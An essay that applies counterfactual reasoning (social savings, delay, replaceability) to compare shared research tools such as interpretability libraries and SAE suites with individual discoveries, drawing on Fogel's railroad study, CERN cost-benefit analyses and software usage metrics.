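# The counterfactual value of shared research tools compared with individual discoveries

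## Research tools, discoveries and the question of what each one changed

A research tool is anything that one group makes once and others reuse to produce results, such as an instrument, a material, a dataset, a software library or a trained model. A discovery is a finding about the world or some system, expressed as a claim that can be true or false. The counterfactual value of either is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. People rarely measure that difference and usually rely on counts of users and citations instead.

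Usage and citation counts alone can't show what a research tool or a discovery changed, because they don't record what would have happened without it. Suppose one group releases a software library for looking inside language models, and a hundred projects use it over the next few years. Another group publishes a single finding about how such models work, and a hundred papers cite it. Some of the projects would have gone ahead with home-made code, and some of the papers mention the finding only in a list of related work. Someone else might also have released a similar library the following spring, or published the same finding.

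A contribution is a discovery rather than a tool if it could be false. A software library may have bugs and a microscope may distort, but neither is a claim. Philosophers also speak of discovering things, not only truths, and Schindler argues in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* that 53 years of Nobel Prizes in Physics fit Thomas Kuhn's account of such discoveries. Finding a new particle still counts as a discovery under this test, because it amounts to claiming that the particle exists and has certain properties, which could be false.

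Tools and discoveries also help produce each other. *Predictable serendipity*, a study of more than 750 major discoveries, traces those commonly called lucky to the first use of a powerful new tool. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a discharge tube led to X-rays. This is good evidence that new tools precede many surprising discoveries, but weaker evidence that any particular toolmaker mattered, since another might have supplied the microscope a little later.

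### Looking inside language models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and why they produce their outputs. It is a convenient field for comparing tools with discoveries because it is young and has produced plenty of both.

A language model reads text in small pieces and passes each piece through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each piece, called the model's internal activations. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the mechanisms it produces, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the activations mean. They look for features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as structures in the activations that predict the presence of a concept and also have a causal effect on it. One well-known discovery is a feature for refusal, a single direction in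 the activations. Researchers can shift the activations along this direction to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

Individual neurons (single entries in the list) are mostly poor candidates for features, since the same neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. This has not been established for large models.

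A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling these shared features apart. It is a small second network that takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from one place in the model, turns them into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

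The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used, each entry has its own learned threshold, and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. For a Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters, $\mathbf{x}$ has 2,304 numbers and $\mathbf{f}$ has at least 16,000. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ corresponds to one direction in the activations. Researchers read the passages of text that activate an entry and sometimes succeed in working out what it stands for. Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

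None of this work can start until a researcher can get at the activations, which ordinary software for running models does not make easy. Several software libraries exist to expose them. Other groups release trained components, or a model suite, which is a family of models that its makers publish together, often with the training data and intermediate versions. Six of these tools matter most here:

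- TransformerLens, a library that the researcher Neel Nanda created in 2022, loads more than 9,000 open language models and lets a user record any internal activation, or edit, remove or replace it while the model runs.
- NNsight does the same kind of job for any model written in PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks. Its companion service, NDIF, runs experiments on shared remote machines, because large models do not fit on ordinary ones: Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a figure of about a terabyte of memory just to load a model with 530 billion parameters.
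- SAELens is a library for training, loading and analysing SAEs, and it works with the two libraries above.
- Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can search more than 50 million features and similar vectors, see what text activates them, and use them to steer a model.
- Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open set of more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million learned features between them, for its Gemma 2 models.
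- Pythia is a model suite led by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe 16 models of between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, with 154 saved stages of training for each.

Pythia's main purpose is to provide language models saved at different stages of training. All the models were trained on public data in a known order, so a researcher can compare a small model with a large one, or the same model early and late in training, and can look up which data it had been trained on by that point. Of the other public suites that Biderman and colleagues surveyed, the best offered 30 saved stages.

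Toolmakers often get little research out of their own release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 3 models after it had moved away from fundamental research on SAEs. The team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it hopes others will find the suite useful. If such a release proves valuable, it will be through work like *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built the suite in response to a surge of work with SAEs, so a count of SAE papers after the release would include a trend that was already under way. The first Gemma Scope may have contributed to that trend.

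A tool's listed uses can also come largely from its own developer. The TransformerLens project page lists eight pieces of research that involved the library, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them. The list is short and is not a sample of all users, but it is a reason to check whether other people use a tool.

### Cases that are partly both

Many contributions are both a tool and a discovery. The early papers on SAEs, for example, gave other researchers a method and claimed that it finds directions which people can interpret and which affect the model's behaviour. That claim could be wrong or only partly right; Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that many of the extracted features are illusory or have no causal role. If so, the method also loses much of its value, since people use it because they believe the claim.

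Gemma Scope resembles a dataset, since it is a large body of numbers for other people to analyse, but nobody would have used the computing power to produce it without the earlier finding that SAEs work at all. An estimate of its value should therefore take the SAE method as given and count only what the release added. Otherwise the same value is counted twice, once for the people who found the method and again for the people who applied it at scale.

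A paper can also contribute both a tool and a discovery. *SAEBench* releases a set of tests and more than 200 SAEs, and reports that better scores on the field's usual proxy measures do not reliably indicate practical usefulness. The Pythia paper introduces the suite and uses it to show, among other things, that after about 65,000 training steps, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to do better on questions whose key terms are more common in their training data. Smaller models largely do not show this pattern.

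It makes sense to assess the two parts of such a paper separately, by estimating how soon another team would have released a comparable suite and how soon another team would have noticed the change at 65,000 steps. The second estimate depends on the first because seeing the change requires copies of the model saved at many stages of training. If the suite had come later, the finding probably would have too.

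### Counterfactual value, delay and replaceability

The idea of counterfactual value is familiar from advice on careers and charity. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages the person's spine. The paramedics would have saved the person without the damage, so the bystander's action had negative counterfactual value even though the person survived.

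Analysing research contributions requires two more ideas, the next best option and delay. The next best option is what users would have done if the tool had not existed, or had existed but had not been open to them. The second case applies to TransformerLens, an open library that came after a closed tool called Garcon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that tool as a core piece of Anthropic's internal infrastructure for interpretability. After leaving Anthropic and finding the public tools frustrating, Nanda modelled the main features of TransformerLens on Garcon. Delay is how much later a comparable tool or discovery would have come without the contributor.

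Suppose ten groups study language models, each writing its own code and publishing two studies a year. Then all ten adopt a shared library, and each publishes three a year. Over the next five years they publish 150 studies with the library. They would have published 100 with their own code, so the library can have added at most 50.

If someone else would have released an equally good library 18 months later, the groups would have been finishing three studies a year each from then on anyway. The library therefore added ten studies a year for 18 months, or 15 in total, a tenth of the number implied by the list of users.

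If the later library had been only half as helpful, some of the gap would have remained. Write $G$ for the yearly gain over the next best option, $D$ for the delay, $g$ for the yearly gain that is left once the substitute exists, and $T$ for the whole period:

$$V = G \cdot D + g \cdot (T - D)$$

With $G = 10$, $D = 1.5$, $g = 5$ and $T = 5$, the value is 32.5 studies. A study is a crude unit, and the formula ignores the chance that an early study leads to further ones. Still, the value rises from 15 to 32.5 because of a judgement about how good a library that never existed would have been, and most of the uncertainty comes from judgements like this.

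The same reasoning applies to a discovery. If a rival team would have published the finding six months later, its counterfactual value is whatever people did differently because they knew it six months sooner. If nobody acts on the finding for a year, having it early adds almost no value, however many papers cite it afterwards.

Replaceability is higher the sooner and more fully someone else would have supplied the same thing, and the less time and money they would have needed. In the example, the equal library is a fuller replacement than the half-as-good one. Time and money matter because an early release saves others from spending them on a substitute. Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which rules out most academic groups as alternative suppliers. A library for exposing activations needs far less, and several rival libraries now exist.

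Low replaceability is not the same as high value. Nobody would have hurried to replace a library that no one needs.

In writing about careers, the EA Forum, a discussion site and wiki on doing good effectively, defines a person's replaceability by how much the impact of a role would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. Its example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which another surgeon would have performed. Psychologists use the term in a related way. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg study how the ease of replacing someone affects how responsible others hold that person for an outcome. Their work is evidence of how people assign credit and blame, which may not match how much difference the person made.

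All such estimates are uncertain, so it is usually more honest to give a range than a single number. As the EA Forum's *counterfactual reasoning* points out, people often do not know what would have happened otherwise, even after the event.

### Who needs the estimate, and the order of the work

A researcher choosing between building a library and pursuing a result needs to estimate their counterfactual value in advance. 80,000 Hours argues that work in crowded areas generally adds less, because someone else would probably have done it soon afterwards. It also warns that a new project can stop someone else from starting a better one, which applies well to tools. It is not obvious whether these considerations favor tools or discoveries. Many people can see that a field lacks a library, so several may be about to write one. Or everyone may be waiting for somebody else to write it, while prestige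 draws many people to discoveries. In a field as small as interpretability, neither kind of work may be crowded. Nanda usually explains that open problems remain unsolved because the field has too few people.

Funders also have to consider whether a project would have found the money without them. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. The site may have made a large difference to research, but any one of these funders made little difference if the others would have covered the gap. Hiring and prize committees judge past work, and have to compare a candidate credited with a famous finding with one whose software other people used to make their findings.

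The same steps apply, in the same order, to every tool and discovery. The first is to state what users would have done without the contribution. The next is to trace who used it and who depended on it, and to separate its effects from selection effects, since strong projects may adopt a good tool but would have done well without it. The remaining steps are to estimate how soon a substitute would have come, divide the credit for joint results between the maker and the users, and subtract any harm the contribution made possible.

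## Stating what would have happened without the tool

Every estimate of a tool's value assumes some alternative, and the choice of alternative often matters more than anything else in the calculation. Take an invented library that exposes a language model's internal activations, and suppose that 100 projects a year use it. A project takes 30 researcher-weeks in all, one of which goes on getting at the activations. Home-made code would turn that one week into four, and an older, clumsier library would turn it into two. Someone else would have released an equally good library after a year and a half. Over five years, the library's value could then be any of these:

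| What users would have done without the library | Calculation | Value in researcher-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no project could have gone ahead | 100 × 30 × 5 | 15,000 |
| Written their own code for all five years | 100 × 3 × 5 | 1,500 |
| Written their own code until the equally good library came out | 100 × 3 × 1.5 | 450 |
| Used the older library until the equally good one came out | 100 × 1 × 1.5 | 150 |

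A list of users can lead readers to credit the library with whole projects, though the mistake is obvious when set out as above. In *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025) give real figures for XSEDE, which gave American academics shared supercomputers and support from 2011 to 2022. In its last six years, $200 million of spending on XSEDE supported research funded by $4.5 billion in grants, more than twenty times as much. But if the government had bought the same services from commercial firms, it would have paid only two to three times what XSEDE cost. Snapp-Childs and colleagues call the larger ratio leverage and warn against treating it as a return, since the same research usually depends on other facilities too.

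Home-made code is a realistic alternative for a few months, but over five years somebody would probably have shared their code, so 1,500 is too high. Whether 450 or 150 is more accurate depends on how many people would have put up with the older library. The alternative can also differ between users. A group with a good engineer might have written its own code in a few days, while a student might have picked another topic.

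In *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures*, Florio, Forte and colleagues (2016) give the economists' version of the rule, which is to count every benefit relative to a world without the project. One measure they suggest for knowledge that spreads to outsiders is the costs those outsiders avoid. For software, that could be the price of an equivalent product or, if nobody sells one, the cost of developing it. The development cost makes sense only for users who could have built the software themselves, because the others would have gone without it.

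### The formula for a tool

The simplest useful formula is

$$V = n \times s \times D - C$$

where $n$ is the number of uses a year, $s$ is what each use saves compared with the next best option, $D$ is the delay in years, and $C$ is the cost of building the tool and keeping it working. With 100 projects a year, three researcher-weeks saved on each and a substitute after 1.5 years, the library saves 450 researcher-weeks before costs. This is the earlier calculation for the ten groups with the yearly gain split in two, because $n$ and $s$ need different evidence. Uses are fairly easy to count. The saving on each use and the delay are much harder to estimate, and an error in either has just as large an effect.

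Suppose the library took 60 researcher-weeks to write and takes 20 a year to maintain. Over 18 months that comes to 90, which leaves a net value of 360 researcher-weeks. The release may also have stopped another team from writing its own version. If that version would also have taken 60 researcher-weeks, the field would have spent that time with or without the release, so the net value rises to 420.

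If the substitute would never have been quite as good as the tool, the tool's value includes a second term, as it did for the ten groups. Here the term is $n\,s'\,(T - D)$, where $s'$ is the time each project still saves compared with the substitute and $T$ is the number of years that people use the tool. If each project in the remaining three and a half years saves half a week, the term is 175 researcher-weeks. The term can also be negative, because a field sometimes settles on the first tool to appear and never builds the better one that would have come later. If each project then loses half a week, the library's value before costs falls from 450 to 275 researcher-weeks.

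### A tool that exists but is not open

"Without the tool" can mean that nobody made it, or that its makers kept it to themselves. Suppose a company writes a software library for its own researchers, who use it for 40 projects a year, and then releases it to outsiders, who use it for another 100. All 140 projects would have been slower if the company had never written the library, but only the 100 outside projects would have been slower if it had kept the library private.

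If the saving and delay are the same for everyone, the library's existence is worth 630 researcher-weeks and its release is worth 450. In practice the delays would probably differ, since the company's own engineers might have written a replacement within a month while outsiders waited for someone willing to publish one. The costs of creating and releasing the library also differ. Someone who pays a company to release an existing library should count the cost of documenting it and answering outsiders' questions, but not the cost of writing the code.

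The baseline for estimating TransformerLens's counterfactual value is a world that already has Garcon, while the baseline for Garcon is a world in which Anthropic's researchers had no such tool.

*Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016), a cost-benefit study of the particle accelerator at CERN, estimates the monetary value of access of this kind. Physicists developed a program called ROOT to analyse data from the accelerator's experiments, and would have needed it even if nobody else used it. The study therefore counts only the savings to users outside physics, who numbered about 25,000 in 2013 and worked mostly in finance. Those who would otherwise have bought a commercial licence saved up to €17,000 a year, while those who would have used R, a free statistics program, saved nothing.

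The study assumes an average saving of €1,500. People who chose ROOT when R was also free presumably had a reason, so a saving of zero is probably too low for most of them. But with a range this wide, the average is mainly a judgement about how many users would have paid for a licence, which download counts don't measure.

### Fogel's railroads

The model for this kind of calculation is the economic historian Robert Fogel's study of American railroads. In an article in 1962 and a book in 1964, Fogel argued that heavy use of the railroads proved little about their effect on the economy. If they had been slightly cheaper than older kinds of transport and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic and made almost no difference. He was responding to the many historians who thought it obvious that railroads had transformed the American economy, and to Walt Rostow, who called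 them decisive in starting its self-sustained growth.

Fogel calculated what he called the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as how much more society would have had to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

$$\text{social saving} = (c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}) \times Q$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the costs of a unit of transport before and after the railroads, and $Q$ is the amount railroads actually carried. If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. The formula is the same as $n \times s$. It has no delay term because Fogel asked about a single year, 1890, and imagined an America with no railroads at all.

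Fogel found that railroads saved more than a third of national income if wagons were the only alternative. With canals as the alternative, they saved only about 1% of national income on farm goods moving between regions, and no more than 4.7% of national product when he extended the calculation to all freight.

The saving on traffic within regions was harder to estimate because many farms were far from any canal. A railroad didn't save a farmer the cost of sending crops by wagon if that would have cost more than the crops were worth, because the farmer would have grown nothing there. So Fogel also worked out how people would have adapted. He studied the terrain much as a canal engineer would and concluded that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building. He also assumed better roads and allowed the most remote farmland to go out of use. Depending on which of these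 changes he included, his estimate of the saving within regions fell as low as 0.8% of national product.

Albert Fishlow, who made similar estimates, found that the trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the social saving. They carried a lot of traffic, but mostly along routes that already had good canals. Similarly, the most popular function in a software library may be one that any user could write in an afternoon.

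Fogel's claim that canals could have replaced much of the railroads' service has held up less well than his estimate of the total loss. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) measured each county's access to markets using the cheapest freight routes between counties by rail and water. As railroads spread between 1870 and 1890, farmland became more valuable where access improved. They estimate from this that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that new canals or better country roads could have made up little of the loss.

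Farmland was only part of the economy, so this loss is closer to Fogel's results than it sounds. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) puts the loss for the whole economy at 3.2% in the 2016 study and 2.7% in Fogel's. The two studies therefore reached similar totals by very different methods, though they differ on how well canals could have replaced railroads.

Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, reaches a far larger figure by letting the canals develop differently. In his model of a world without railroads, canal companies choose what to build. They build several times as many links as they really did, but still leave many places cut off, and output in 1861 is 45% lower. Swisher describes this as an upper bound, since better transport is the only source of growth in the model. The figure is an outlier and I would not lean on it, but he is right to consider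 how the alternative would have developed.

Without the tool, the next best option would have developed differently. NNsight, for example, appeared in a field that already had TransformerLens. Without TransformerLens, NNsight's developers might have worked faster because the need was greater, or they might have had fewer potential users to build for.

### Projects that nobody would have tried

Calculating the social saving means assuming that people would have shipped just as much without railroads, whatever the cost. They would usually have shipped less, so the method overstates their gain. The error is largest when an innovation makes something much cheaper and people respond by doing much more of it. In an estimate Leunig works through for British passenger trains in 1865, when rail travel cost an eighth of the stagecoach fare, the social saving is about 4.5 times the passengers' real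 gain.

The same correction applies to the library. Suppose that 20 of the 100 projects a year would never have started if the researchers had had to write their own code. Those researchers would not have spent three extra weeks to do the project, so being able to do it was worth less than three weeks to them. If that value is spread evenly between zero and three weeks, it averages 1.5 weeks, and the library's value before costs falls from 450 weeks to 405.

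The correction is small because the library makes one step much faster but shortens the whole project only from 33 weeks to 30. A tool that cut the whole project from a year to a week would need a much larger correction.

This counts only what the researchers themselves gain, and other people may gain more. Hornbeck and Rotemberg make the equivalent argument about railroads. Nineteenth-century factories generally produced less than was efficient, for example because of high markups or difficulty borrowing. When railroads gave them access to more customers and they expanded, the extra output was worth more than the extra materials and labour used to make it. Fogel's method leaves this gain out, so his figure is no longer an upper bound.

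They estimate that, with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, on top of Fogel's 2.7%. If fewer people would also have immigrated to America, they estimate a loss of 27%, and most of the difference comes from that assumption.

Research resembles those factories in one respect, which is that most of the benefit of a good study goes to people who did not pay for it. The full formula therefore needs a separate term for new projects:

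$$V = n\,s\,D + m\,b\,D + n\,s'\,(T - D) - C$$

Now $n$ counts only the projects that would have gone ahead anyway, $m$ is the number of new projects a year, and $b$ is what each new project adds for everyone, compared with what the same researchers would have done otherwise. If each of the 20 new projects also saves other groups ten weeks, $b$ is 11.5 and the new projects are worth 345 researcher-weeks. The other 80 projects add 360, for a total of 705.

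So the same 20 projects can lower the estimate to 405 or raise it to 705. The higher figure is right only if the researchers' other work would have been of no use to anyone else, which is rarely true. If that work would have helped other groups just as much, the estimate is 405 again.

### Rebuilding once and rebuilding everywhere

Replacement cost is what it would take to build a tool again, and it can be very different from what users would lose without the tool. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated both for open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, but that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite every package it uses.

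As Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou got the smaller figure by using a standard model of software costs to estimate what each package would cost to write. They got the larger one by multiplying each estimate by the number of companies that use the package, which counts the same work again for every user.

It is hard to imagine companies each writing their own version of the same software. Doing so would cost them $8.8 trillion, more than twice the roughly $3.4 trillion that the world spent on software in 2020, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. After the first few had finished, one of them would have offered to sell its version, or several would have agreed to share the work. Many others would have done without. The $8.8 trillion is a sort of social saving, calculated as if everyone used exactly as much software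 as before and nobody could cooperate.

Whitacre's main objection is that companies could buy software instead of building it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this in an appendix, where one firm recreates each package and charges for it, and Whitacre reads their result as $177 million. That seems too low to be the whole answer, because it is a small fraction of the $4.15 billion that the packages would cost to write, and sellers would need to recover their costs. Still, the largest of the working paper's three figures for the same software is about 50,000 times the smallest.

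The $4.15 billion estimate also has problems. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that estimating software's cost from its lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work. More importantly, replacement cost leaves out what users lose while they wait. If the invented library vanished, someone might rewrite it in 60 researcher-weeks, but its users would lose 300 weeks for every year the rewrite took. A better estimate of the loss is the time needed to write one replacement plus $n \times s$ for each year without it. Replacement cost alone is a fair guide only if someone would start at once and finish quickly.

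The CERN study includes GEANT4, a program for simulating particles that is also used in medicine. Here too, Florio and colleagues assume that each organisation that used the program without contributing to it would otherwise have paid the full cost of developing its own. This gives a total benefit of €2.8 billion, 80 times the roughly €35 million that GEANT4 had cost to develop by 2013.

The study's expected net benefit for the entire accelerator is €2.9 billion, so nearly all of it depends on that assumption. If the outside organisations had jointly written one substitute, the saving would have been much closer to €35 million. This does not show that the accelerator was a poor investment, because the study's other estimates are deliberately cautious and exclude any practical use of the accelerator's discoveries. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on a proposed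 larger machine, makes the same assumption, again counting the full production cost for every user that did not contribute.

### The formula for a discovery

For a discovery, the corresponding formula is

$$V = w \times D - C$$

where $w$ is the yearly value of the discovery to follow-on work, and $D$ and $C$ are again the delay and the cost. Suppose a finding about language models saves 25 groups four weeks a year each, because they stop pursuing an explanation that turns out to be wrong. If a rival team would have published it six months later, its value before costs is 50 researcher-weeks. To match the library's 450 with the same delay, it would have to save other groups 900 weeks a year.

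For a discovery, as for a tool, the report should state carefully what would have happened without it. Some groups would have suspected the truth anyway, and others would have run a quick check before committing months to the wrong explanation. A discovery can also exist without being available to outsiders, since a company may choose not to publish it. The value of publishing is then what outsiders gain before one of them would have made the same discovery.

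The yearly value $w$ is usually much harder to estimate than $n \times s$. A user can say roughly how long it would have taken to write some code, but few people can say what they would have worked on if they had not read a particular paper. Florio and colleagues faced this problem with the Higgs boson, which was discovered with the accelerator at CERN in 2012. They say that nobody knows what a later discovery would have cost society, and they set the value of its unpredictable future uses at zero. But they include €3.2 billion for what the public would pay just to know such things, based on a survey of students.

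Setting $w$ to zero is defensible in a cautious study of a single project, but it would be a bad choice when comparing a tool with a discovery, because the tool would look more valuable only for having benefits that are easier to price. A wide range for $w$, even from almost nothing to several times the value of the tool, is more useful than a zero that stands for "unknown".

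## Finding out who used a tool and who needed it

The number of uses in the formula, $n$, depends heavily on what counts as a use. An open library leaves several kinds of record: downloads, stars (bookmarks on GitHub), citations, mentions in the text of papers, and other programs that depend on it. Evaluators can also ask its users. Roughly, the records earlier in this list are easier to get but less informative.

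### Downloads and stars

Most open Python libraries are distributed through PyPI, a public index. Its download figures may include downloads by mirrors, which copy packages in bulk, and by automated builds, according to PyPI Stats, a site that reports the figures. An automated build can reinstall a project's libraries every time someone changes the code, so one busy project can produce thousands of downloads.

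SimBA is a package for analysing animal behaviour. Its *Download Statistics* show 22,208 downloads in the 30 days to November 12, 2026, spread across 877 versions, or about 25 downloads per version. People mostly install the newest version, so automated programs probably made a large share of these downloads. Papers have cited SimBA 465 times in all.

DepScope's package data page, *transformer-lens*, listed 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens on April 30, 2026. Nobody can convert that figure into a number of researchers. As a count of users, it may be far too high for the reasons above, but a single download can also serve a whole group on a shared machine.

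A GitHub star takes one click and may only mean that someone wanted to read the code later. NNsight had 891 stars on April 10, 2026, according to NDIF, and Neuronpedia had 794 on April 14, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. These similar totals don't imply similar use, because people who use NNsight have to install it, while most visitors to Neuronpedia have no reason to look at its code.

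A website's use is better measured by counting what people do there. By June 2025, Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model combine to produce an output. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) gives larger numbers, such as more than 3 billion recorded activations, but these measure how much data the site holds, not how much people use it.

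### Citations

A citation is better evidence, since the author at least thought of the tool while writing up the study. But researchers often use software without citing it. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) recounts a 2016 study in which James Howison and Julia Bullard examined 90 biology articles. Only 65% of the articles mentioned any software, and only 31–43% of the 286 mentions were formal citations. The gap between use and citation is probably wider than these figures suggest, because some of the other studies must have used software without mentioning it.

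Mockus cites 2024 work by Stephan Druskat and colleagues that found no improvement in software mentions since 2015, with more than half giving only a name. David Schindler and colleagues (2023) found that even among formal software citations, only 22% point to the software itself, while about 70% point to an article about it. Semantic Scholar, a large citation index, omits 23% of the citations that point directly to software. People cite more than ten different items for the statistics package lme4, and counting any one of them finds only about half of the citations.

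The maintainers of TransformerLens, an interpretability library, ask users to cite the library itself, while NDIF asks users of NNsight, another interpretability library, to cite a conference paper. Indexes track citations to papers much better than citations to software, so a comparison of citation counts would probably favor NNsight even if researchers used both libraries equally.

Citation counts also include people who never used the tool. OpenKIM, which collects formulas for the forces between atoms, has a working system for spotting them called *Deep Citation*. Its classifier reads the sentences around each citation and counts the paper as a use if they show that the research used a formula, but not if they only list the formula among several available ones. When the full text isn't available, the classification is a guess based on the title and abstract. The system gives a confidence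 level for each classification, and readers can correct mistakes.

For an interpretability library with a few hundred citations, one person could check by hand in a few days which papers used it and which only cited it. NDIF lists 32 papers as research using its service, and has an automated search for papers "citing or using" its tools. Someone would need to sort the results of such a search in the same way before using them to estimate $n$.

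### Mentions in the text

Searching the full text of papers for software names catches uses that reference lists leave out. Wu and Murray (2026), in *The software space of science*, started with a dataset of software names that a trained model had picked out of 20 million articles. They merged different spellings, and their final dataset covered about 1.3 million papers from 2004 to 2021. The statistics program SPSS had the most mentions, with 329,080, followed by R with 186,737. The top 20 tools received about 35% of all mentions.

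They then measured how far each field specialises in each tool:

$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{\text{tool's share of mentions in the field}}{\text{tool's share of mentions in all fields}}$$

A value above 1 means the field mentions the tool unusually often. FlowJo, a program for analysing measurements of single cells, has more than 30,000 mentions, but its value is above 1 in only one of 22 broad fields. R appears in 167 of 170 narrower fields. Over time, fields kept more of their specialised tools from one five-year period to the next.

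A field can keep a tool for reasons other than merit. Wu and Murray note that geneticists went on using Excel for years after learning that it turns gene names such as SEPT2 into dates. FlowJo benefits from its close ties to particular instruments and file formats. Users might lose a lot if such a tool vanished tomorrow, because they would have to retrain and convert their files. But its counterfactual value depends on what they would have lost if it had never existed, which is much less, because they would have settled on something else. Long and loyal use can therefore be a misleading sign of a tool's counterfactual value.

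Text searches work poorly for a young field. Wu and Murray kept only the 520 tools with more than about 990 mentions, and their data end the year before TransformerLens appeared. The searches also make mistakes. Druskat and colleagues found that between 23% and 46% of the extracted names in their samples did not refer to software.

### Code that depends on other code

If a program won't run without a library, its developers have at least chosen to build on that library. Mockus used such dependencies in the other large 2026 study of scientific software, which covered 18,247 scientific projects. The study combined a near-complete copy of the world's public code with two indexes of academic papers, producing a dataset with 71 million links.

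Only 11% of these projects had any other project depending on them. PyTorch had 12,864 dependents. The correlation between dependents and stars was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A cryptography library had 9,459 dependents but 150 stars, while a version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow had 790 dependents and 25,422 stars.

The correlation between dependents and citations was weaker and less certain. Mockus matched 137 projects with papers that named them and found a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding more papers that named projects raised it to 0.14. When Mockus instead used the publications that projects declared as their own, the sample grew to 1,067 and the correlation was 0.13. The relationship is probably real, but it is too weak to estimate one measure from the other.

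Mockus also tested the links between papers and code against a set of papers annotated by human readers. Of these, 65 named open software and should have been linked to it, but the system found none of the links. The readers had mostly found the names in methods sections, while the system relied on abstracts, web pages and reference lists. Mockus therefore had to rank tools by how many software projects of any kind depend on them. A library popular with web developers ranks high by that measure even if few scientists use it.

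Dependencies reveal tools that aren't mentioned in papers. In a biomedical software study that Mockus describes, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that a package called isoband was among the most central 1%, though no paper in their data mentioned it. Two packages with 2,000 to 3,000 mentions each were less central than the typical package. However, a package can be central because a popular one includes it, and many people who install it that way may never run it.

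More than 500 public projects depend on TransformerLens, according to a comment by Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a 2025 appeal for donations. They include projects from Meta and from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. This count is probably the most useful single figure for the library, but it excludes all private code, and public projects on GitHub include many abandoned experiments.

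The clearest evidence of SAELens's use comes from another tool, Neuronpedia, which reported in January 2026 that it uses SAELens heavily. The same organisation runs both, so this is weak evidence of demand from outsiders. Neuronpedia's attribution graphs also rely on circuit-tracer, an open library that can run on NNsight. A visitor who makes one graph could therefore appear in the usage figures for Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer and NNsight, and adding those figures together would count the same experiment three times.

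### Asking the users

Only a tool's users can say what they would have done without it, and even they may be guessing. Several commented on the appeal for donations to TransformerLens. Callum McDougall called the library invaluable to the creation of ARENA, a training course that includes interpretability. Nanda, who declared an interest as the library's creator, wrote that it was popular and that people had often complained to him about the problem the money would solve. The commenters were informed, but they were encouraging others to donate, and none described what they would have used instead.

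NDIF asks people to email when they publish work that used its tools. This is an easy way to learn about successful uses, but it misses people who tried NNsight and gave up, and projects that never led to a publication.

It is better to ask users about one recent project at a time, including what the tool did in it, how they did that step before, and how long it took then. People answer these questions more reliably than "how valuable is this library to you?", and the answers give $s$ directly. A survey should also include people who considered the tool and chose another, since they know the next best option well.

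Users' choices can be more revealing than what they say. In August 2026 Neuronpedia replaced the software behind all its public services with an engine it had built from scratch. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that on one large model the new engine handles more than 40 times as much text per second as a standard library. While checking it, the developers also found errors in the output of rival engines.

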